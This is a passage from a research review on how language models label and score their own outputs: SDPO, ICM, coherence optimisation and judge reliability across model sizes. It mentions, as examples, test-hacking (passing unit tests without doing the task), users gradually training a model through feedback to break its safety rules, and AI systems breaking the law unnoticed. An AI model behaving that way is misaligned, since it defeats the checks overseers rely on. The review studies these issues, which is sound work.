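| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO improved accuracy on held-out test cases for the training problems, so the original gains were real, but they did not carry over to new problems. In science, SDPO and GRPO reached about the same average accuracy in the subject they trained on. But training Qwen3-8B on one science subject with SDPO lowered its average accuracy elsewhere by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

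Adhinarta and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the reward, that the labeller is close to the ideal next model. If it is, moving towards the labeller should raise the expected reward. They used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated, −1 for opposite) to compare the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise reward on unseen problems. On the programming problems, the similarities for the three models above were −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06 with SDPO, and 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42 with GRPO.

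In On-Policy Self-Distillation, a related method for mathematics, the extra context seems to have contributed nothing. The labeller is given a reference solution and also runs in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student runs with that mode off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two differences separately. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on three mathematics competitions. Training raised this to 33.1% when the labeller was given the right solution, 33.2% when it was given the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it was given no solution. When the labeller's thinking mode was also off, the student stayed at about 20% in all three cases. The student had learned to think aloud, which is mostly what the log-ratio rewarded.

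Step-by-step comments on the student's reasoning may be more useful context than a reference solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used a separate critic model to write such comments. Students trained with them scored 5.3 points higher than students whose labeller saw a reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than students trained with GRPO. The comments lowered the probability of the tokens where the reasoning failed and left the rest mostly unchanged. A reference solution may take a different route from the student's, so it can make sound steps look wrong.

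Before training, a simple check can show whether the score separates right attempts from wrong ones. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) reports that on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score performed close to chance, and every version of training that used it did worse than GRPO. On biology questions, the score separated attempts better, and SDPO training succeeded.

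### The user's next message as context

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations by giving the labeller the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the model can re-score its original answer token by token.

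Their theory connects this reward to the likely-replies method. If the model updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then for a user's message o:

log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x) = log p(o | x, y) − log p(o | x)

The left side is the self-distillation reward. The right side measures how much more probable the message becomes once the answer is known. With a further assumption about how users choose their messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the average of this quantity is the user's reward for the answer, minus a normalising term. They call the assumptions idealised. The normalising term depends on the answer as well as the prompt, unlike the corresponding term in DPO, so it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared. The score therefore might not rank them as the user would.

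The formula also predicts the wrong sign in a typical case. A user is more likely to ask for a formal rewrite after an informal draft than after a formal one, so by Bayes' rule, seeing that request should make informal wording more probable. In the researchers' own example, Qwen3-8B instead gives less probability to informal words such as "Hey" and "Just". This is probably because the prompt tells the model to use the future message to guide its answer, so the model follows the message as an instruction instead of using it as evidence of what the draft looked like. This is why the method can work, and it also means the score reflects how the model interprets a request.

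Training on real conversations produced modest gains. Training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges chosen because they contained feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the win rate to 50.7% but lowered the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. Messages unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, produced rewards close to zero.

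In a test, Qwen3-4B learned to write for a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 250 exchanges the researchers reversed the user's preferences, and the model soon reversed its style. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones, so users could gradually train a model to break its safety rules.

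## Labels that predict one another

The methods so far score one answer or one pair of answers at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a whole set of labels at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a base model can easily predict from one another. The developer supplies unlabelled examples and a one-sentence definition of the labels. The developer can then train an ordinary reward model on the resulting labels, so ICM replaces only the annotators in the usual process.

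### Scoring a set of labels

Each example x is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label y is True or False. To score a set D of labelled claims, hide one label, put all the other labelled claims in the prompt, and read the probability that the model π gives to the hidden label. Doing this for every label and adding the logarithms gives the set's mutual predictability:

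P(D) = Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples. But "everything is True" is also a rule, and a very easy one, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts pairs of labels that cannot both hold, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Under the consistency rules, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True, and neither can two different answers to the same mathematics problem.

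Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works. Hacking them means passing the checks without doing the task.) Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity every label in a row has the same one:

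| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The top row has the labels the researchers want. After seeing honesty labelled as more harmless than lying, a model predicts that correct code will be labelled as more harmless than hacking the tests. The second row reverses every label. It also follows a single rule, and does worse only because the model predicts labels that use "harmless" in its usual sense. The third row labels both honesty and hacking the tests as more harmless than their alternatives, which fits no familiar idea of harmlessness.

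The bottom row shows how weak the penalty for contradictions is. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The all-True row then scores about −14.3, higher than the correct row's −21.1. Each contradictory pair lowers the score only as much as a 0.04 drop in mutual predictability would. In practice, maximising U also left many contradictions, so the search repairs them directly as well.

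### The search

A thousand True-or-False labels can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try. ICM begins with eight randomly labelled examples and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
2. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other current labels.
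3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the new set anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. It can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on, and later it mostly accepts improvements. ICM needed two to four steps per label on average.

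The first version of the paper by Wen and colleagues gives an example of how the search corrects a wrong label. The set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labelled True, and the search adds "5 + 5 = 10". The two answers for 5 + 5 cannot both be True, and 10 fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the search relabels "5 + 5 = 8" as False. Because of such corrections, starting from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately in a test on one dataset. The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples as a compromise, because the model performs close to chance with no labels, and the search often gets stuck when every example starts with a random label.

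### Results against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. In TruthfulQA it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and in Alpaca it decides which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless. The last task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. Accuracy on new examples, in per cent, was:

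| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (true) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (true) | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (true) | 77.0 |

Where true labels exist, ICM comes within about a point of them, except on TruthfulQA, where it fell moderately short with the 8B model. The researchers write that they thought this was too good to be true, so they reran the experiments with the labels removed from the data file. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

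In the Alpaca experiment, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM therefore beat cheap, noisy annotation, which many developers buy, but the result is little evidence of how ICM compares with careful human judgement.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out a more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result, which is that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the true labels. The rule requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule forces them to share a label. If the model correctly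 labels London False, the rule makes the other three False too. The search therefore uses information from the true labels about which answers belong together, though not about which group is True.

The gender task stands in for work that people do badly. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy on the test posts, and only 53.8% of their training labels were correct. ICM reached about 80%, so its labels were far better than those a developer could have bought. But most of this ability was easy to elicit. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the same base model with a slightly different prompt and no labelled examples.

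To test whether these models simply tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues took the true labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with ICM's labels always did substantially better. The researchers suggest that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task, which would make even the wrong ones easy to learn from. That could also be a drawback, because errors that follow a rule can teach the student that rule, whereas random errors tend to cancel out in training.

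### An assistant trained on ICM labels

The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. ICM normally puts every labelled example into one prompt, which is impossible when each runs to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues instead divided the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the part left out. When labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident about.

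The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers using the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained one assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction-following. Finally, the two assistants answered the RewardBench prompts, and a reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus scored their answers.

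The assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained on ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, and was 2.5 times as fast on the two chat sections.

This is strong evidence that a base model can supply much of the signal that developers buy from annotators. But a reward model did the final scoring, so the result doesn't show which assistant people would have preferred. On RewardBench's answer pairs, the reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79%, and the one trained on the same number of human labels did better. The human-label model's lead was clearest on two difficult sections, one in chat and one in mathematics, where it reached 66% and most of the other reward models were close to chance. When human labels were scarce, ICM had the advantage,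 with its 5,000 free labels beating 512 human ones by 6%.

Results in the first version of the paper had looked more favourable to ICM. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku using an unsupervised reward model, which scored 75.0% on RewardBench against 72.2% for a human-supervised one. The assistant won 60% of comparisons with a counterpart trained using the human-supervised reward model. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of comparisons with that counterpart.

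### A cheaper route to similar labels

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM account for its performance, and found that a much simpler procedure, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, performs about as well. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few labelled examples. The model first labels some examples without any labelled ones in its prompt. Eight of those labels go into the prompt while it labels a second batch, and labels from the second batch go into a longer prompt for a third. The procedure never computes mutual predictability, although labels after the first batch depend on earlier ones.

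The researchers measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a prompt without examples and a long prompt with true labels. Bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap when the researchers also removed contradictions between rounds. Even prompts with two randomly labelled examples closed 53–93%. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of prompts with true labels. Much of the apparent gain on these datasets therefore comes from showing the model the format of the task. Performance without examples was so low partly because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models tend to predict a number next.

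Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires true labels. ICM is also slow, because every step re-scores the whole set. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

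Nearly matching true labels also depended on using small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 more points. The label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs collapsed to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. A likely explanation is that a few thousand labels mainly show a model which of its existing abilities to use, while tens of thousands also teach it something new, which it cannot learn from its own labels.

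### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together:

coherence = Σ log₂ π(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The negative base-2 log of the probability that a model gives to a set of answers is the number of bits needed to write them down in a code based on the model. Answers that follow from a few shared principles need fewer bits than unrelated or contradictory ones, because each makes the others easier to guess. In this account, a debate between two copies of a model searches for coherence exactly, and bootstrapping does so approximately. ICM uses a close variant of this measure, in which each answer depends on all the others and not only on the earlier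 ones.

In their example, a model answers which sauce it uses on burgers and which on fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.3. The other four combinations pair mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. Taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each likelier than mayonnaise (0.35 against 0.3). But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup, so considering the answers together changes the choice.

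ICM's score also picks mayonnaise here, but it would do so even if the model assigned a probability of only 0.01 to both answers being mayonnaise. Each mayonnaise answer would still predict the other perfectly, so mutual predictability would be zero, its highest possible value. Coherence would fall to −6.6 and would no longer favor mayonnaise. Mutual predictability measures how well answers support one another and largely leaves out how plausible the whole set is. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores usually agree when there are many answers that depend only weakly on one another.

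To connect coherence with truth, they consider a learner that has N true labels and chooses answers by balancing accuracy on those labels against coherence. With probability 1 − δ, its overall accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2 × (coherence of the true answers) + log₂ e

Suppose the true answers take 100 bits to write down and δ is 0.05. Then 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, and 1,000 labels guarantee only 36%. The guarantee is stronger when the true answers are more coherent under the model. Another theorem uses a related bound to support measuring coherence with a model as close as possible to the source of the true answers. Qiu and colleagues consider a pretrained language model the best one available.

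They acknowledge that a method with the best guaranteed minimum may not be the best in practice, and that they did not compare it with rival methods. The theorems also assume some true labels, whereas ICM has none. They conjecture that pretraining can take the place of those labels, and give an informal argument for this.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly re-answered 100 mathematics problems with its own answers to other problems in the prompt. Over 100 runs of the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so many runs had fallen from their peak accuracy by the end, and identifying the best round requires true labels.

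In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike without explaining photosynthesis any better. The researchers say they picked a setup where the effect was especially clear.

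### The most salient concept

Coherence favours true answers only when they fit together better than the alternatives. Falsehoods can also be consistent with one another, as in conspiracy theories, but Qiu and colleagues argue that most such falsehoods clash with what a model learned in pretraining. That argument is reasonable for fringe beliefs but less reassuring for mistakes that most of the training text shares.

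A set of labels can also be coherent because it tracks a different concept from the one the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants to know which of 1,000 political statements are factually correct. Wording usually reveals a statement's political leaning, so a model might predict each label with a probability of 0.9 if the labels track leaning. If they track factual correctness, which often depends on facts the model hasn't learned, the probability might be only 0.7. The mutual predictability is then about −105 for leaning and −357 for correctness. Even if the instruction made correctness a million times more plausible at the outset, that would add only about 14 points on the same scale. For the correctness labels to score higher, the instruction would have to make them easier to predict on many examples. The search therefore tends to find the most salient concept, the one the model picks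 up most readily from the examples, whether or not the developer asked for it.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated the simplest version of the problem with poems. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing a base model has learned about good poems points to this reader's private taste. This obstacle is smaller when the model has already learned about the taste. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to generate examples of the values of particular groups, but someone still has to specify the group.

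In the poem test, the wanted concept was missing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the wanted concept is present alongside a more salient one. They used bootstrapped few-shot labelling instead of ICM because ICM takes so much compute. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true claims from false ones.

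The mathematics test used GSM8K problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a line saying that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random. This uninformative line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution, a less salient feature, changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and a change of tense by at most 2.

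The political test closely resembles the calculation above. It used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, with labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, nearly every method's labels still matched leaning better, and the only exceptions combined many probes.

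Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped few-shot labelling, ICM's closest relative, was the exception, so it does not always label by the more salient concept.

### Rare cases and questions without answers

The standard benchmarks also conveniently have roughly equal numbers of True and False examples. Shrivastava and colleagues built this balance into their bootstrapping by filling each prompt with half True and half False examples. Someone looking for malicious code would not have balanced examples, since nearly all code is harmless.

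Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method reached an AUROC above 75%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on simple labelled comparisons of numbers never used the unbalanced data, so it reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B, though only 67% with the 8B model. Imbalance didn't always reduce performance on GSM8K, where some probes worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

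The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this as the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. The ideal share was 100%, and 50% would mean that scores varied as much for the opinions as for the mathematics. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, even though some separated right from wrong solutions well. According to Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapped few-shot labelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

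Such failures are easy to spot when the correct labels are known. But these methods are mainly meant to label things that people cannot check, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways nobody would notice. In those cases, labels for the wrong concept would look just as coherent as labels for the right one. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes and adding some easy labelled examples. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three kinds of test.

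## How reliability varies with model size and type

How large a model must be to label its own answers depends partly on how the developer will use the labels. Picking the better of two answers only requires that the better one get the higher score. Discarding every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right also requires the scores to be calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. In either case, the scores are more useful if rewording the question doesn't change them.

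A model can do well on ranking accuracy, calibration or robustness to wording without doing well on the others. If it gives every right answer a 0.99 probability of being correct and every wrong answer 0.98, it ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A model that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are right, but it can't rank them. Ranking accuracy mostly rises with model size. The evidence on how size affects calibration and sensitivity to wording is thinner and partly contradictory.

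### Verdicts from small models

Garg and colleagues write that larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones as judges. Their verdict-probability results on RewardBench, in per cent, support a weaker claim. The last column leaves out mathematics:

| Instruction-tuned model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Average | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4 | 52.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
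| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 67.2 | 98.2 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.6 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 87.9 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9 | 80.6 | 46.3 | 86.1 | 68.5 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 83.1 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 84.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.3 | 42.6 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 59.9 | 49.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 55.9 | 75.3 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
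| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7 | 95.3 | 59.5 | 91.7 | 82.6 | 90.3 |

Llama-3-8B is the largest of the three Llama models but has the lowest average, while Qwen2.5 improves by 9 points from 3B to 7B. Llama-3-8B belongs to an older generation than the other two Llama models, so the table isolates the effect of size only within Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). The larger model has the higher average in both cases.

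Most of the disorder in the ranking comes from the mathematics column. Without it, the three Llama models rank in order of size, and Mistral drops from first among the open models to the middle. Mathematics counts for a quarter of the average but comes from a single set of pairs, on which a judge can score very high or very low depending on whether it favors human or machine-written solutions.

RM-Bench is a better test of whether these models can check mathematics, because GPT-4o wrote both solutions in each pair. Llama-3.2-3B scores 98.2% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but 48.5% on RM-Bench's, and Mistral drops from 96.2% to 52.1%. Of the 12 small models, tuned and untuned, that Garg and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does best on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs with 58.2%, although it was among the weakest on RewardBench's. On code, Llama's accuracy rises with size from 52.8%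 to 73.9% on RewardBench, but none of the 12 models exceeds 57.3% on RM-Bench. Up to 8 billion parameters, then, a one-word verdict is close to useless for telling a right solution from a wrong one when the same strong model wrote both.

Llama's chat accuracy falls as model size increases, largely because of one set of pairs that should be easy, in which a strong model's answer is compared with a weak model's. The 1B model is right on 83.2% of these pairs, the 3B model on 53.8% and the 8B model on 24.2%. Since chance would give 50%, the 8B model evidently detects a difference between the answers but usually scores the worse one higher. It is also more accurate than the 1B model on four of the six sets in the Chat Hard section, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

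The choice of prompts may explain some of this. Garg and colleagues chose the prompts by testing them on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which gives the smallest model an advantage. They also seem to have used an unfiltered version of RewardBench. Their percentages for the easy set are consistent with a total of 805 pairs, more than twice as many as in the benchmark's Chat section, so the set may include pairs that the benchmark's designers later removed.

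Specialised training had mixed effects. Qwen's coding model judged about as well as Skywork's trained reward model, but all four mathematics models did worse than both Skywork and the general instruction-tuned models. Garg and colleagues suggest that the mathematics models had learned to write out their reasoning and so were bad at replying with a single word. If so, their low scores may understate their ability to check mathematics.

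### Base models against tuned ones

Garg and colleagues also tested the base versions of six models. They published those results only for the separate sets of pairs, but averaging them in the same way as for the tuned models gives:

| Model | Average, base | Average, tuned | Safety, base | Safety, tuned | Code, base | Code, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.0 | 71.5 | 59.5 | 80.5 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
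| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3 | 76.9 | 52.2 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.9 | 69.1 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 54.4 | 73.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 | 78.1 | 54.6 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.8 | 68.5 | 59.3 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 77.7 | 85.1 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 83.1 |

The tuned version always has the higher average. Llama-3.2-1B's large gain is partly an artifact of the mathematics pairs, where tuning raised its score from 23.5% to 88.1%. Safety scores improve most consistently, by an average of 23 points, compared with 4 for code. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a tuned model that scores refusals highly may be reproducing what it learned from human labels. Tuned models may also follow the prompt better, and the safety prompts describe every answer as a refusal.

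A base model can still be a good judge. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B outscores the tuned Llama-3-8B by 6 points. Wen and colleagues found that base models using ICM's labels did far better than commercial chat models that saw no examples. The comparison favours the base models because their prompts held up to 160 labelled examples, but it shows that a base model can know more than its answers without examples suggest.

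### Larger labellers

Researchers noticed early that bigger models make better labellers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced a way of training a chatbot on AI judgements of harm, tested base models on 438 multiple-choice comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. More capable models were significantly better at identifying harm.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They gave each model a post and two summaries. The model generated reasoning about which summary was better, then assigned probabilities to the tokens "1" and "2". The researchers averaged these probabilities over both orders of the summaries. The smallest model's preferences matched people's on 62.7% of pairs, the middle one's on 73.8% and the largest one's on 78.0%.

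Human annotators on this dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, by an earlier estimate, so the largest labeller did about as well as a person. The comparison may slightly overstate how well it did, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the annotators had been confident. The models had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, so the usual kind of preference training is unlikely to explain why agreement rose with size.

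Wen and colleagues found a similar trend for ICM on TruthfulQA. It did moderately worse than training on true labels with Llama 8B, but nearly as well with Llama 70B. This comparison covers only one dataset and two model sizes, and the consistency rule for that dataset used the true labels.

### Calibration and self-evaluation

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the calibration of base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They sorted each model's predictions by confidence into ten equal groups, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, the average gap shrank as models grew, and it shrank further when the prompt contained worked examples.

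Reliability depended heavily on question format. The models were well calibrated when they could see lettered options and answer with one letter. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, both accuracy and calibration were worse, even at 52 billion parameters.

Kadavath and colleagues then had each model answer a question and give a verdict probability for its own answer, that is, the probability that the answer was true. Without examples, these estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples they became reasonably calibrated, and the largest model's answers were much more likely to be right when it rated them above 50%. The examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who only needs to rank answers may not need them.

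Preference training can damage a model's calibration without damaging its ranking of answers. The RLHF-trained models in the same study looked badly overconfident, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, if the logit of "True" is 5 higher than that of "False", the division lowers the probability of "True" from 0.993 to 0.88. It makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Finding the right divisor requires some questions with known answers.

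More recent models do not show the same improvement with size. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models on questions about general knowledge (TruthfulQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and medicine (MedMCQA), then had them judge their own answers. The table gives each model's accuracy and the AUROC of its verdict probability, both as percentages. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

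| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | AUROC | MMLU accuracy | AUROC | MedMCQA accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 42.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 50.9 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 40.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7 | 73.1 | 48.1 | 66.3 | 30.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 71.2 | 38.5 | 66.8 | 19.1 | 66.9 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36.5 | 57.2 | 34.9 | 66.9 | 20.2 | 65.2 |

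Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models assess their own reliability about as well as large ones. They call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it captures only how well the models' verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, so the study does not show whether calibration in the usual sense improves with size.

Even for separation, the comparison is not quite fair to large models, because each model judged its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found that smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. If a large model and a small model separate their own right and wrong answers equally well, the large model is probably the better judge, because its mistakes are subtler. Testing that would require all the models to judge the same answers.

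GPT-OSS-120B is the oddest case because its verdicts were at chance on all three datasets, yet the log-likelihood of its answers separated right ones from wrong ones with AUROCs of 62.7%, 64.9% and 74.3%. It also graded all the models' answers against the reference answers, so it can compare texts. It is a reasoning model, and requiring a single-letter reply may have hurt its verdicts, but Kapikiran and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

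### When the question is the hard part

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) offers a general explanation for such failures, drawn from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank call such extra requirements task demands, and propose that they reduce the performance of small language models more than that of large ones.

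To test this, they measured each ability in an easy and a demanding way, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, the easy way was to read the model's probabilities and the demanding way was to ask it a question, much as Hu and Levy had done. For two reasoning tasks, the model either chose between given answers (easy) or wrote its own (demanding).

For every task except word prediction, the study measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. If a small model scores 90% with the easier method and 50% with the more demanding one, the gap is 2.2. If a large model scores 95% with the easier method and 90% with the more demanding one, the gap is about 0.75.

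In Hu and Frank's tests, the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for word prediction, number puzzles and, barely, grammar, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. The older Pythia family mostly showed no trend. The gap also narrowed as a single model trained. OLMo 7B predicted words well early in training when Hu and Frank read its probabilities directly, but improved more slowly when they asked it for the next word.

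On problems with a tempting wrong answer, log-likelihood can become less accurate as models grow, because a better model of human text also predicts common human mistakes better. In one such problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher average log-likelihood than the tempting one, although they scored other, stranger answers higher still. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer.

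Judgements of answer quality show a similar pattern to the grammar results. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi described earlier, having to compare two answers in one prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B but not that of GPT-4o. However, a low score does not always mean that a model knows more than the test detected. The small models that failed on RM-Bench's mathematics may have been unable to find the error.

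### Sensitivity to wording

If small models are worse at comparing answers, their verdicts should also depend more on how the question is asked. Lee and colleagues found that smaller labellers were more likely to favour a summary because of its position in the prompt. Their largest labeller's agreement with people on summaries was fairly stable, ranging from 75.7% to 78.0% across ten prompts with different instructions and up to two examples, but it fell to 69.8% with eight examples. They report these comparisons only for the largest model, so the results don't show that stability rises with size.

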